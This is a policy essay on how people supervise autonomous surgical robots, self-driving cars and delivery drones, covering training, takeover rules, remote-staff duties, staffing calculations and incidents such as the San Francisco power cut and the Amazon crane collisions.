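A Washington State lawsuit over the da Vinci robot shows the risks of a surgeon's early operations. In 2008, Fred Taylor was his surgeon's first unsupervised patient with the robot, after two supervised operations. The manufacturer had advised surgeons to begin with simple cases and to avoid obese patients, and Taylor was obese. A hospital could require a second surgeon to approve a surgeon's first several unsupervised patients. No single number of supervised operations suits every surgeon, so the supervisor should sign off on observed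 skills as well as the number of operations completed.

The Fundamentals of Robotic Surgery, a curriculum developed by surgeons from several specialties, teaches skills for robots under the surgeon's direct control. For autonomous functions, a hospital has to add drills for failures such as a blocked camera, a frozen arm or a power cut. The whole theatre team should take part, because the nurse has to find the manual instruments and the anaesthetist has to manage the delay.

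Under American College of Surgeons principles, the responsible surgeon must be present for the critical parts of an operation but may be elsewhere, and immediately available, during the rest. The surgeon decides which parts are critical, so someone could argue that milling is routine because an autonomous robot does it. Hospitals should rule this out by classifying all autonomous cutting as critical, and should require the surgeon to stay within reach of the patient and the controls.

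The backup a hospital needs depends on what the robot could injure. For knee surgery, the hospital needs a second surgeon who can do the operation manually and a way to reach a vascular surgeon quickly. An engineer or a manufacturer's representative can help diagnose a fault, but neither should decide whether to continue. The representative in particular has a commercial reason to avoid switching to manual surgery.

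The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, already requires a time-out before surgery, when the team confirms the patient, procedure and site. The team can use the same pause to check the robot's plan. In September 2025, the Commission and the Coalition for Health AI issued voluntary guidance advising hospitals to set up AI governance, train staff and monitor the quality of their AI tools. A hospital can use this guidance to decide which committee approves a surgical robot, but it is too general to determine where the surgeon should stand.

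### What to tell the patient

Jacobs wants patients to understand who or what is performing the operation, what results and complications to expect, and who is accountable if something goes wrong. For the bone mill, the surgeon can explain that the robot cuts by itself while the surgeon watches, and that the team may have to finish by hand. The patient should also hear how many of these operations the surgeon has done, and should be able to choose manual surgery where that is reasonable.

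In 2006, Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on the case of a patient who had suffered nerve damage after a hip replacement with Robodoc, an early bone-milling robot and a forerunner of TSolution One. The court held that a surgeon who uses a new method must tell the patient that it may carry unknown risks. The patient still lost, because the doctors had warned of nerve damage. A consent form for a new robot should therefore cover the known complications and the limits of the evidence.

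This conversation should also cover the surgeon's financial ties to industry. San Loh, Norton and colleagues (2026), cited by Jacobs, found that higher industry payments to surgeons were associated with more robotic surgery. Companies may be paying surgeons who already favour their robots, but a patient deciding between robotic and manual surgery still has good reason to ask about such payments.

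### Operating at a distance

In telesurgery, the surgeon controls the robot remotely. In 2001, surgeons in New York removed the gallbladder of a patient in Strasbourg over a connection with a delay of about 155 milliseconds. Kelly writes in *Telerobotic surgery is advancing around the world. Will the US embrace it?* (2026) that companies are preparing for wider use.

Delay reduces the surgeon's precision. If an instrument moves at 20 mm per second and the surgeon sees the result 0.2 seconds later, the instrument has moved another 4 mm by then. Surgeons can compensate for some delay by moving more slowly. A varying delay is harder to adapt to, so the hospital should set limits on both the delay and its variation.

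If the connection to a remote surgeon fails, even a robot that normally only copies the surgeon's movements has to respond without instructions. Holding still is usually the safest choice, unless the instrument is pulling on a blood vessel. The robot should clearly signal the loss to both the remote and local teams. When the link returns, it should not resume movement until the remote surgeon has matched the position of the controls to the instruments and the local team has agreed.

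For telesurgery, the hospital needs a surgeon beside the patient who can withdraw the instruments and complete the operation. This requirement weakens the case for telesurgery in places with no surgeon, but a general surgeon who can control bleeding and finish an open operation may be available where a specialist is not. The teams should have a second data link and a separate voice line, since a single failure could otherwise cut off both the controls and voice contact between the teams.

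Much of this remains open. The Society for Robotic Surgery's July 2026 agenda, *Regulatory Boundaries and Emerging Frameworks in Robotic, Incisionless, and Distributed Surgery*, includes sessions on how to handle delay and the transition to a safe state, and on which problems belong to device regulation. Licensing falls outside device regulation. Jacobs notes that a surgeon operating across US state lines needs the appropriate state licences, and that liability becomes more complicated across national borders. The two hospitals should agree in writing who checks the surgeon's competence, who can stop the operation and who handles a claim.

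### Should surgeons write more rules?

Jacobs argues that surgery needs common standards for AI before patients are harmed. He compares surgery with aviation, which became safe through standardisation, training and certification. He adds that the American College of Surgeons and the Joint Commission made surgery safer by setting standards in the last century. Lee and colleagues also want practice rules for each level of autonomy, whatever regulators decide about the devices.

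There is a reasonable case for relying on existing law. The FDA already reviews the robots, hospitals already control surgeons' privileges, and courts can apply negligence law to new machines without waiting for new rules. Detailed rules could be out of date within a few years. They could also favour large companies, which Lee and colleagues see as a danger of stricter device approval. RAPS's *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* reports that industry and patient groups have asked the FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements in its draft guidance and align the draft with other guidance.

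Lawsuits are a slow way to learn what surgeons should do, and most near misses never reach a court. The Washington Supreme Court ruled on Taylor's operation nine years after it took place, and even then it did not decide how a hospital should train surgeons.

Patients may also find it harder to sue manufacturers as robots become more autonomous. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the US Supreme Court held that federal law blocks many state-law claims over devices that have premarket approval. Patients can generally still bring such claims over devices with 510(k) clearance, the usual route for today's robots. If the FDA requires premarket approval for highly autonomous robots, an injured patient may have little choice but to sue the surgeon or hospital, and the surgeon would then be in what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, blamed for the failure of a system they had little control over.

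The case for new professional rules is strongest where the FDA has no authority, such as over the surgeon's presence, training and readiness to convert. These rules could be short and apply to many robots. Surgeons have less reason to write their own requirements for stopping times or alarms, because device standards already cover these and engineers can test whether a robot meets them.

### A one-page protocol for a knee replacement

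A hospital could start with the following protocol for autonomous bone milling. The numbers are illustrative, and the hospital should adjust them to its robot, its patients and the results of its practice drills.

| Stage | What the team does | When to stop or convert |
|---|---|---|
| Before the day | The surgeon confirms current privileges for this robot and for manual knee replacement, and explains the robot's role to the patient | The surgeon lacks either privilege, or the patient declines the robot |
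| Time-out | The team checks the patient, side, plan and implant; the nurse confirms that manual instruments are in the room; the surgeon tests the pedal and stop button | Anything does not match or work |
| Registration | The surgeon touches three known points on each bone | Any point is more than 1 mm out: register again, and convert after a second failure |
| Milling | The surgeon holds the pedal, watches the cutter and does nothing else; a second surgeon is available within five minutes | Soft tissue nears the cutter, a marker moves, or the screen and the knee disagree |
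| Any stop | Anyone may say "stop" or press the button; the surgeon withdraws the cutter and checks the tissue | Convert at once if there is serious bleeding or damage |
| Restart | The surgeon identifies the cause and checks the known points again | Convert after 10 minutes without a restart, or after a second unexplained stop |
| Conversion | The surgeon finishes with manual instruments, and calls the second surgeon if needed | The robot stays out of use for the rest of the operation |
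| Afterwards | The nurse records each stop and its cause; the surgeon tells the patient about any conversion | After an unexplained stop, the robot stays out of service until an engineer has checked it |

The 10-minute limit takes account of the tourniquet that surgeons often use to reduce bleeding in the leg, commonly for no more than about two hours. Two 10-minute delays would use a sixth of that time. Without a limit, the team may keep trying to get the robot working because each attempt seems likely to succeed, and leave too little time to operate manually.

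## What drivers and remote staff must do

A surgeon supervising a robot is in the room and watching. The person who has to step in when a self-driving car needs help may be in the driver's seat watching a film, or in an office in another state looking after hundreds of cars. Regulators have had detailed rules for the person in the driver's seat for several years, but rules for remote staff are newer and vary much more from place to place.

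### Taking back control

UN Regulation No. 157 has governed takeovers from automated lane-keeping systems since 2021. It applies on motorways and similar roads, originally at up to 60 km/h and, since a later amendment, at up to 130 km/h. The fallback user must stay in the driver's seat, belted and awake. The car monitors signs of this, such as blinking, head movements or use of the controls. If it has detected fewer than two kinds of sign in the past 30 seconds, it warns the user. If the warning lasts 15 seconds, the car must prompt the user to take over.

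The request to take over driving, called a transition demand, combines a visual signal with a sound or vibration. The car also stops any film playing on its own screen. Within four seconds, the warning must become stronger and include vibration. The car keeps driving throughout. If the user does not respond, it may begin to stop, but no earlier than ten seconds after the request unless there is a severe failure.

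When a handover is foreseeable, for example because the motorway ends, the car must request it early enough to stop in time if nobody takes over. At 130 km/h, the car covers 361 metres in ten seconds. Braking at 4 metres per second squared, the usual maximum for this kind of stop, takes another 163 metres. The request must therefore come at least 524 metres before the end of the motorway. The car must deal with an imminent collision by itself, because no user could be ready in time.

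Some failures occur without a request for the user to take over. California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* says a fallback user must also be receptive to evident failures of the vehicle. For example, someone who feels the car lurch after a tyre bursts should not wait for a dashboard message.

California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires training for safety drivers in test cars, including practice at recovering from hazardous situations. The training must also match the driver's experience to the maturity of the software, so a company should not assign new drivers to its least developed system.

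### What counts as being ready

The draft UN Regulation No. 185 calls a user who is ready to drive "suitably engaged". Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council, a campaign group, want to change what this term means. GlobalAutoRegs' *GRVA Workshop on ADS Implementation Kick-off Meeting* (2026) summarises the proposals they took to a UN working group in Sydney in October.

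The current text relies on where the user is looking and whether they are touching the steering wheel. A late drafting correction, also recorded by GlobalAutoRegs, made it refer to "the" area relevant to driving, implying there is only one. The five sponsors would let the user look at several relevant areas, presumably including the mirrors. Instead of touching the wheel, the user would have to be physically in a position to work the controls. The user would also need to have responded appropriately to the transfer of control.

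The last change is the most useful because a driver who is steering sensibly is much more likely to be ready. Drivers can rest a hand on the wheel while half asleep, or look at the road without taking much in.

The car has to give up control gradually so that it can check whether the user is steering sensibly. Under a companion proposal, the automated driving system (ADS) would keep the vehicle safe until the handover is complete, reducing its own steering and braking as the user takes over. If the vehicle started to respond unsafely, the system could take back more control. The drawback is that both would briefly be driving. A user who swerves round an object that the sensors have missed might feel the car pulling back towards it, and after a crash it could be hard to establish whether the user or the system was in control. Makers would need to test such swerves with real drivers.

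The sponsors also want changes to the warnings:

- A visual signal, plus a sound or vibration, would continue until the handover ends.
- The warning would grow stronger if the user was slow to re-engage, and ease off once the user was re-engaging with time to spare.
- If the user had to respond immediately, the warning would include vibration.
- An early notice, such as a message that the motorway ends in two minutes, would not count as the start of the handover.

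The car would stop any films and games it provides when the handover starts, as No. 157 already requires. Music and navigation could continue. The car cannot make the user put down a phone, though, and people holding a device took more than a second longer to respond in the takeover studies.

The car may also have to refuse a request to drive. If a passenger wakes up in a vehicle that needs no fallback user and asks to drive, the current text could be read as requiring the system to start handing over control. The sponsors would allow the handover only if the system determined that the passenger was available to drive.

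None of this will bind carmakers soon. The working group has until January 2029 to deliver draft amendments, so the first approvals under No. 185 will probably use the existing wording.

### If nobody responds

Under the proposals, if the user is still not suitably engaged when the time runs out, the car would have to abandon the handover and bring itself to a mitigated risk condition. If the user had started the handover, the car could carry on driving. In both cases, it would have to notify the user promptly that the handover had ended, and why. If there was too little time for a safe handover, the car would skip it and stop, because stopping is usually safer than giving control to a startled driver.

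Where the car stops matters because stopping in the lane of a fast motorway replaces one danger with another. Canada's proposed wording lists the lane, the shoulder and a parking space as possible stopping places. Canada would require the system to select a stopping condition as well as try to reach it, but the UN group has postponed deciding what to do when a badly chosen place contributes to a collision. Under the group's draft guidance, the test is instead whether the car reached a safe state in the way the manufacturer's safety case describes. A poor choice of stopping place might therefore not count as a failure if the safety case allowed it, so an approval authority should examine that part of the case closely.

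### Four kinds of remote work

If nobody is in the driver's seat, the car sends requests for help to an office. The UK's October 2026 paper sorts the terms for this work into four categories but doesn't assign duties to them. In the table below, the duties for remote assistance and remote driving come from California's rules, and the others are suggestions.

| Category | What the person does | Who drives | Main duties |
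|---|---|---|---|
| Remote termination | Disables the automated features until someone withdraws the order | Nobody, once the vehicle has stopped | Follow written triggers; check that each vehicle has stopped safely; record who gave and withdrew the order |
| Remote fleet management | Observes the vehicles | The ADS | Notice lost connections and stranded vehicles, and pass them on |
| Remote assistance | Gives information or advice | The ADS | Train for each type of request; be able to stop the vehicle; follow first responders' instructions |
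| Remote driving | Steers, brakes and accelerates | The remote driver | As for assistance, plus a personal permit and a good driving record |

Remote assistance can easily become driving. Suppose a robotaxi stops behind a parked lorry and requests permission to go round it. The remote assistant misses a cyclist at the edge of the picture and approves. If the car still checks its path and waits for the cyclist, the assistant has only given advice. If it follows the answer without checking, the assistant is in effect driving, with a delayed picture and no brake pedal. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the UN group's draft guidance uses both "remote intervention" and "remote interaction" to mean support for a system that continues to perform the entire driving task. A company can test whether its cars check an assistant's answers by giving them wrong ones in simulation and counting how many they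 act on.

The EU bars remote operators from driving fully automated vehicles. This removes one source of error, but if the software cannot move a car, the car must stay where it is until someone arrives.

GlobalAutoRegs lists an industry best practice that separates remote staff's interactions with vehicles from their interactions with people, who would include frightened passengers and police officers. The UK's categories leave out interactions with people, although a firefighter trying to get a car moved needs someone who can talk to them as well as operate the system.

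### California's rules for remote staff

California approved the most detailed American rules on 28 April 2026 and is phasing some of them in. The rules apply to commercial services as well as tests.

A remote driver needs a state permit and must have held a driving licence for at least three years. The driver may have no more than one violation point, no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone, and no conviction for driving under the influence in the past ten years. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must also follow the limits on working hours and take drug and alcohol tests, like drivers in a cab. The company must train and certify each person for each type of driving task, keep a current list of who is certified for what, and explain how it prevents fatigue.

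Remote assistants face lighter rules. California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) is the January 2026 version of the testing rules, the last the department put out for comment before adoption. It dropped an earlier plan for individual permits and required assistants to hold a valid driving licence, but not to have a clean record. They would still need training and certification for each type of request, and the ability to bring the car to a controlled stop and keep it there. Staff choosing a detour for a heavy lorry could not rely only on an ordinary map app, because such apps don't show where heavy vehicles may legally go.

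The lighter treatment makes sense if the software actually checks the assistant's advice. If it doesn't, an assistant can cause much the same crash as a remote driver, and the company should hold both to the stricter standard.

The January text set no minimum number of staff. A company had to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many people must be available, so the state would be judging the company's method. A reviewer should ask how that method would work on the worst day of the year.

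### Emergency services

Driverless cars have repeatedly got in the way of emergency responders. In July 2026 Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, wrote to the industry about this "clear pattern". According to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026), the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances and firefighters, and failing to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison called this a "functional insufficiency", which suggests that he considers it a defect in the driving system and would not accept better phone support alone as a fix.

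The letter named no companies or incidents. Local media had reported that a Waymo car in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to an apartment fire in late May. Claims Journal reports only that NHTSA would schedule meetings by the end of the month to ask for solutions, though some trade coverage described that date as a deadline for fixing the problem. The agency's planned voluntary guidance, still at the comment stage, may also include chapters on emergency responders and remote assistance.

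California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced that companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds. In the January text, this covered both a dedicated phone line and a two-way voice link on the car. The person answering had to have situational awareness of the vehicle, so a recorded message was not enough. Staff also had to be able to immobilise the car, move it as an official directed, or let the official move it.

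The other time limit applies when an emergency official sends a message closing an area to driverless cars. The company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid the area. The cars may take longer to get out. A car one kilometre inside the area, in traffic moving at 10 km/h, needs six minutes. Officials should therefore send the message early and not expect the area to be clear of driverless cars two minutes later.

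A police officer also has to know whether the car is driving itself. California's January text required an indicator in the cabin that first responders could see and understand. Japan has proposed adding an external lamp to the UN rules. It cites surveys in four countries in which about 70% of people wanted to be able to tell from outside whether a car was driving itself.

### How many people a fleet needs

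If a company runs 1,000 driverless cars and each needs help once an hour, for 30 seconds on average, remote staff do 30,000 seconds of work an hour. An hour has 3,600 seconds, so about 8.3 staff are busy on average.

Nine people would seem to be enough, but requests come in at irregular times. Call centres use the Erlang C formula to work out the resulting queue. If *a* is the average number of busy staff, *c* the number on duty and *s* the average length of a request, then

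chance of waiting = X / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + aᶜ⁻¹/(c−1)! + X), where X = (aᶜ/c!) × c/(c−a)

average wait = chance of waiting × s/(c−a)

| Staff on duty | Requests that wait | Average wait, all requests | Requests that wait over 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 76% | 34 seconds | 39% |
| 10 | 49% | 9 seconds | 9% |
| 12 | 18% | 1.4 seconds | 0.5% |

Twelve people give good service, although each is idle nearly a third of the time. Removing three of them to save money would make the average wait about 24 times as long. Keeping twelve desks filled day and night takes about 58 employees if each spends 35 hours a week at the desk.

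The formula assumes that cars send requests for help independently of each other. That is true when the cause is a double-parked van, but not when something affects the whole city at once.

Suppose the traffic lights go out and each car now sends a request every six minutes, ten times as often as before. The 1,000 cars at first send 167 requests a minute, enough to keep 83 people busy, but twelve people can answer only 24 a minute. A waiting car does not send another request, so the queue levels off once most of the fleet has stopped. After ten minutes, about 700 cars are standing still. The number settles at around 860, and each car waits about 35 minutes for an answer.

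Calling in more staff helps little. With 24 people on duty instead of 12, about 710 cars would still be stopped. Cutting the number of requests works better. If the software could handle nine out of ten dark junctions unaided, 12 people would be enough. Staff could also give one answer for every car at the same junction, and the company could stop taking bookings and park cars as they finish their trips.

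Emergency calls need separate staff, because a firefighter in the general queue would also wait 35 minutes. These calls are rarer than routine ones but longer. Twenty calls an hour, lasting five minutes each, keep an average of only 1.7 people busy, but answering 98% of them within 30 seconds takes five people. California's rule doesn't exempt the other 2%, so a company would need more people or a way to pull others off routine work immediately.

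### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco left Waymo robotaxis waiting at dark traffic lights for remote staff. Waymo had programmed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent remote staff requests to confirm that it was safe to go. The company suspended the service and later said its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

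Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self Driving Vehicle News*, reports that nearly 1,600 Waymo vehicles stalled. Waymo had only about 1,000 cars in the Bay Area at the time, so the figure probably counts stoppages, with some cars stopping more than once.

Waymo's fleet did better than the imaginary one above because its software handled many of the junctions without help. It still failed in the same way, with cars waiting in the road for remote staff who were busy with other cars. Waymo said it would give its cars information about power cuts so that they could proceed more decisively. That should shorten the queue, but the confirmation requests were a safety measure, and Waymo would be removing some of them when junctions are most confusing. It would need evidence that the cars can handle dark signals safely enough without confirmation.

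A power cut can also weaken the mobile network, and the traffic jam delays the crews sent to collect stranded cars. Fleet managers can plan for some of these days, such as 4 July, when Walford reports that San Francisco had to have vehicles towed during gridlock.

The UK's paper suggests possible new UN requirements for how a system should perform when the remote support it expects does not arrive. Such a rule would help a city more than a staffing ratio would. It could require a car to pull out of the traffic lane, wherever there is room, before it requests help, so that cars do not block traffic when many are waiting for remote staff.

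### Tesla's collision under remote driving

Remote driving has risks even at walking pace. A Tesla Model Y had stopped on a dead-end residential road in Houston when a remote operator took over, drove it onto a grassy slope and hit a tree stump at 2 mph. Walford reports that two earlier incidents, in July 2025 and January 2026, also involved remote intervention, but this was the first crash for which Tesla entered the driver as "Remote" in its report to NHTSA.

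Network delay probably does not explain the collision. At 2 mph a car moves less than half a metre in half a second. More likely the operator could not see the stump, or could not judge the slope from a flat picture. A lower speed limit would not solve either problem. The company could check what the cameras show close to the wheels, keep remote drivers on paved surfaces, and send someone in person when the only way out is across the grass.

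Three incidents are too few to establish the "collision patterns" in Walford's headline unless we know how often Tesla's staff drive the cars remotely. Tesla has not published that figure.

### What companies disclose

Other companies are not much more open about their remote operations. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo confirmed that some of its remote assistants work in the Philippines. Senator Edward Markey questioned seven companies as part of an investigation into remote operations. Waymo told him that it had about 70 assistants on duty worldwide at any time, for about 3,000 vehicles. Markey's office reported that none of the seven would say how often their vehicles requested remote assistance.

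Seventy people for 3,000 cars is about 23 per 1,000, nearly twice the number in the worked example. If requests last 30 seconds, 70 people can handle almost three an hour from every car. An outsider who does not know the real rate and length of requests cannot tell whether Waymo has enough staff.

Companies treat these numbers as confidential business information. Their better argument is that publishing the number of requests would penalise cautious software. A car that requests help before passing a fallen power line is behaving well, but a ranking by requests would place it below one that drives on. This is a good reason not to rank companies by requests, but it does not apply to response times, since a slow answer is never a sign of caution.

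An assistant's location matters less than the argument in the Senate suggested. A well-trained assistant in Manila may be better than a tired one in Phoenix if the connection is fast and the assistant knows local road signs and the signals American police use. The company can measure all of this. California asks for the average and maximum delays between car and assistant as part of the safety case. The January text also called for the number, location and response time of the staff who support cars that have stopped themselves.

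The regulator may therefore see much of what the public does not, but it could miss some long stops. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that a driverless car counts as "immobilised" when it needs a human driver at the scene or a remote driver to move it. A car that blocks a junction for 35 minutes, gets its answer from a remote assistant and then drives away by itself would probably not count. Cities that want to know about such stops should ask companies for the longest waits for remote assistance, as well as the average.

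## What drone operators and flight crews must do

A drone that loses contact with its operator over a town has to reach a landing place before its battery runs out, whereas a driverless taxi can stop at the roadside and wait. Much of the human work therefore happens before take-off, when someone decides where the drone will go if it loses contact.

### One pilot, one drone

Part 107, the US rule for small commercial drones, is written for a pilot standing fairly close to the aircraft. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Section 107.19* (2024) makes the pilot directly responsible for the flight and the final authority over it. Before take-off, the pilot checks the weather, the airspace, the people nearby and the control link. In the air, the drone must give way to all other aircraft.

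*Section 107.31* of the Code of Federal Regulations also requires the pilot to be able to see the drone throughout the flight, without binoculars. The pilot must be able to see well enough to tell which way the drone is heading, spot other aircraft and judge whether anyone below is in danger. An observer can do the watching, but the pilot must still be able to see the drone. Someone without a certificate may fly only if a certified pilot is supervising and can take direct control immediately.

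If the control link fails, a pilot who has the drone in view can still watch where it is going and shout a warning, but a supervisor many miles away knows only what the screen shows.

### A company supervising many drones

Delivery companies have moved away from this model under exemptions and air carrier certificates. The FAA's *Drone Normalization Strategy Report* (2026) reports that seven drone operators hold air carrier certificates and describes automation as a way to rely less on individual decisions and actions.

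Part 108, still a proposal in early December 2026, would make this the normal arrangement for BVLOS flights. The training company Pilot Institute quotes its preamble: "the role of the pilot has and will continue to decrease". The operating company would become responsible for safety and would fill two main roles. According to the FAA's *BVLOS Fact Sheet*, an operations supervisor would be responsible for the safety and security of the whole operation, including staff training. Flight coordinators would oversee the aircraft and intervene if necessary. Neither role would require a pilot certificate.

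The fact sheet lists these roles under certificate holders, but Pilot Institute's summary exempts only recreational flyers from having a supervisor. A company that expects to apply for a permit should plan to fill both roles.

According to Pilot Institute, a coordinator would need five hours' supervised experience on the particular model of drone, and five hours every 12 months to stay current. Staff could work up to 14 hours a day and 50 hours a week, with ten hours' continuous rest in every 24 and one day off a week. The drone's controls would be simplified, so a coordinator might be able to order it to land or return but not steer it. This would prevent clumsy flying in an emergency, but the coordinator could not fly round an obstacle that the designers had not foreseen.

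Pilot Institute objects to the lack of any standard test for coordinators and compares them with airline dispatchers, who need a certificate and 200 hours of training (DroneXL, 2025). The comparison is a little unfair because a dispatcher helps plan flights with hundreds of people on board, but a dispatcher also shares responsibility with a captain in the cockpit, and the coordinator would have no captain to rely on. Five hours of normal flights would teach a new coordinator very little about rare failures, so companies should add simulator drills whatever the final rule requires. They should also rotate people off the screens well before the 14-hour limit, because attention fades quickly when little is happening.

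A permit would come with fixed limits, which DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive UAS BVLOS regulatory framework* (2025) sets out:

| Proposed permit | Maximum weight, with load | Maximum active drones | Highest population category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Package delivery | 55 lb | 100 | 3 |
| Aerial surveying | 110 lb | 25 | 3 |
| Civic work under government contract | 110 lb | 25 | 3 |
| Agriculture | 1,320 lb | 10 | 1 |

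The categories run from 1, for nearly empty land, to 5, for the centres of big cities. A company that wanted to exceed a limit would need a certificate and would have to run a safety management system, train staff under a programme the FAA accepts, and pass validation tests. A delivery company in a large city would probably reach the population limit long before it had 100 drones in the air.

### How many drones one person can supervise

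Part 107 allows each pilot one drone at a time unless the FAA grants a waiver. Wing, Alphabet's delivery company, has permission for one pilot to oversee up to 32 drones, and Percepto, which makes inspection drones for industrial sites, has a waiver for 30.

The proposed Part 108 sets no general ratio of drones to coordinators. The 100-drone limit applies to a company's fleet, so it does not determine how many coordinators the company needs. Nilsson (2025) explains in *The BVLOS Rulemaking* that a coordinator could have no more aircraft than one person can manage safely in both normal and emergency conditions. The manufacturer's manual would have to state a ratio, according to Pilot Institute, and the FAA would review, case by case, plans to fly several drones at once.

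*Unlocking Routine BVLOS Operations*, from the drone industry association AUVSI, supports the new roles but says the limits on drones per supervisor could be confusing. Autonomy Global's *The Delta Between Approved BVLOS Operations and FAA NPRM* argues that the draft would let one person supervise a whole fleet in some operations but only one drone in others.

Companies usually support a high ratio with their flight records and with tests of how busy their pilots are. They seldom publish the tests. A simple formula from research on human-robot interaction, which Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich called "fan-out", gives an upper limit:

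drones per person = (attention time + time without attention) / attention time

If a drone needs 20 seconds of attention every ten minutes, one person can look after 600/20 = 30 drones. That would leave the person no spare time, so 15 would be more sensible.

This staffing formula, like the one for driverless taxis, fails when every machine needs help at once. If a thunderstorm reaches all 30 drones and each needs a 20-second decision, the last one waits 580 seconds. At 25 metres per second, it would fly 14.5 km in that time. A long record of uneventful flights doesn't test this, so it is weak evidence that one coordinator can supervise 30 drones. A simulator trial would be better evidence if the company cut the links to several drones during a storm and timed the coordinator's response to the last of them.

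### When the link fails

Losing the control link is one of the few emergencies every drone operator must expect. According to the fact sheet, operators under Part 108 would need adequate communications coverage over their area and procedures for losing contact. In the example below, a parcel drone is 4 km from base, flying at 25 metres per second, when its mobile connection drops. The times are illustrative.

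**Detecting a lost link.** The drone and the control room exchange a message every second. One missing message means little, so the drone waits three seconds before trying a second network. It declares the link lost after ten seconds without a message, by which time it has flown 250 metres. A shorter timer would cause needless diversions, while a longer one would leave the drone flying for longer on a route that nobody could correct. The coordinator can also try the backup link, but should send only the commands in the written procedure. The link sometimes fails in only one direction, so the drone may still carry out commands when the coordinator's screen is blank and nobody can see their effects.

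After losing its link, the drone follows a contingency route that the company loaded before take-off, either home or to a nearer landing site. Flying home at full speed takes 160 seconds, or 267 seconds into a headwind of 10 metres per second, and the battery reserve has to cover the longer time. Before the flight, the coordinator checked that each part of the route had a landing site within range. If the link returns, the drone should stay on the contingency route until the coordinator has checked its battery and position and approved a change.

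An alarm in the control room should show which drone has lost its link, where it was last seen, where it is going and when it should land. The coordinator passes the other drones to a colleague and stops launches on the same route. Neither action needs a link to the missing drone, and stopping launches may prevent another loss.

**Separation from other aircraft.** A drone with its own sensors can still avoid traffic, but one that relies on the company's ground radar can no longer receive warnings. Under Part 108, automated data services could share the contingency route with other operators so their drones keep clear. The coordinator can move the company's own drones and, if the route passes near an airport, phone air traffic control.

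The remaining danger is a crewed aircraft that does not broadcast its position. CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that the proposal would require drones to detect such aircraft only in the busier controlled airspace and over the most densely populated areas. A drone with a failed link over farmland might therefore be unable to detect a crop-spraying plane.

The drone lands at a site that staff have already surveyed, but something may have blocked it since, such as a parked van. In an Amazon test, according to an account from US accident investigators that Adam Report (2025) reposted, staff placed a cart in the delivery area and flew another drone above the one they were testing. The test drone detected the other drone and descended as intended, but hit the cart. It came to rest on the ground, then took off again, which was not planned, and crashed. An automatic landing needs to shut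 down the motors and keep them off. The coordinator can send a ground crew, and call the fire service if the battery might burn.

If the company had called air traffic control, it tells them that the flight is over. It also contacts the landowner. Part 108 would also require operators to report losses of communication and unplanned landings to the FAA. Nobody should relaunch the drone just because the signal has come back.

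### Two Amazon drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, about nine minutes apart. Nobody was hurt. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent website, reproduces the NTSB's factual report on the first drone. The times for the second drone come from the NTSB text on Adam Report.

| Local time | Event |
|---|---|
| 05:30 | The mobile crane arrives at the building site |
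| 06:58 | Amazon's ground crew scans the area from a rooftop and finds no obstruction |
| 07:30 to 08:00 | The crane's crew puts it up |
| 09:49:03 | The first drone's data stops about 150 feet from the crane |
| 09:56:25 | The second drone takes off |
| 09:58:08 | Amazon loses contact with the second drone |

Amazon's crews normally scanned the area twice a day, in the morning and around midday. A crane can be put up in half an hour, so the scans could easily miss one for four hours. The crane was already on the site at 06:58 but not yet standing. A crew that also looked for things that might soon become obstructions could have asked about it.

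The planned route was about 200 feet above the ground, and the crane operator estimated that the crane reached 197 feet. Flying slightly higher would not have been reliable, because this crane model can extend to about 300 feet. Official notices might not have helped either, because builders generally have to notify the FAA of structures and cranes above 200 feet, with stricter limits near airports, and this crane was probably just too short to require notice.

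The second collision was easier to prevent because the second drone took off more than seven minutes after the first one's data had stopped. An unexplained loss of contact should automatically block further launches on a route, even if the coordinator does not yet know the cause, which in this case was a crane.

Shepardson (2025) reports in *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona* that Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries on the Thursday and planned to resume on the Friday, two days after the collisions. The company said its review had found no problem with the drones or their technology, and that it had added inspections for moving obstructions such as cranes. This is hard to accept as a full explanation, because both drones hit a large object in daylight, with calm wind and ten miles' visibility. The operation was therefore relying on the ground crew to find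 obstacles that the drones could not avoid by themselves.

### A European risk assessment, worked through

In the EU, a company delivering by drone in the specific category usually has to work out its staff's duties from the risk of the flight. The standard method for assessing that risk is the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), developed by an international group of aviation authorities. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) adopted version 2.5 in 2025.

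Suppose a 12 kg drone delivers parcels beyond visual line of sight over a suburb with 3,000 people per square kilometre. The drone is less than 3 metres across, has a top speed below 35 metres per second, and flies at 100 metres in uncontrolled airspace.

| Step | Reasoning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial ground risk | Drone of this size and speed, fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre | 6 |
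| Shelter | Most people are indoors, and the drone is too light to break through a roof | 5 |
| Parachute | Tests show that it makes an impact much less dangerous | 4 |
| Air risk | Low flight over a built-up area, outside controlled airspace | Class c, on a scale from a to d |
| Assurance level | Ground risk 4 combined with air risk c | IV, on a scale from I to VI |

Each point of ground risk represents roughly a factor of ten, so the shelter and the parachute together count as a hundredfold reduction, as if only 30 people per square kilometre were exposed.

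A better parachute would not reduce the assurance level any further, because air risk c leads to at least level IV however low the ground risk is. The company would do better to collect data on local air traffic. If it can show that few crewed aircraft fly there, the authority may accept air risk b, which would lower the assurance level to III.

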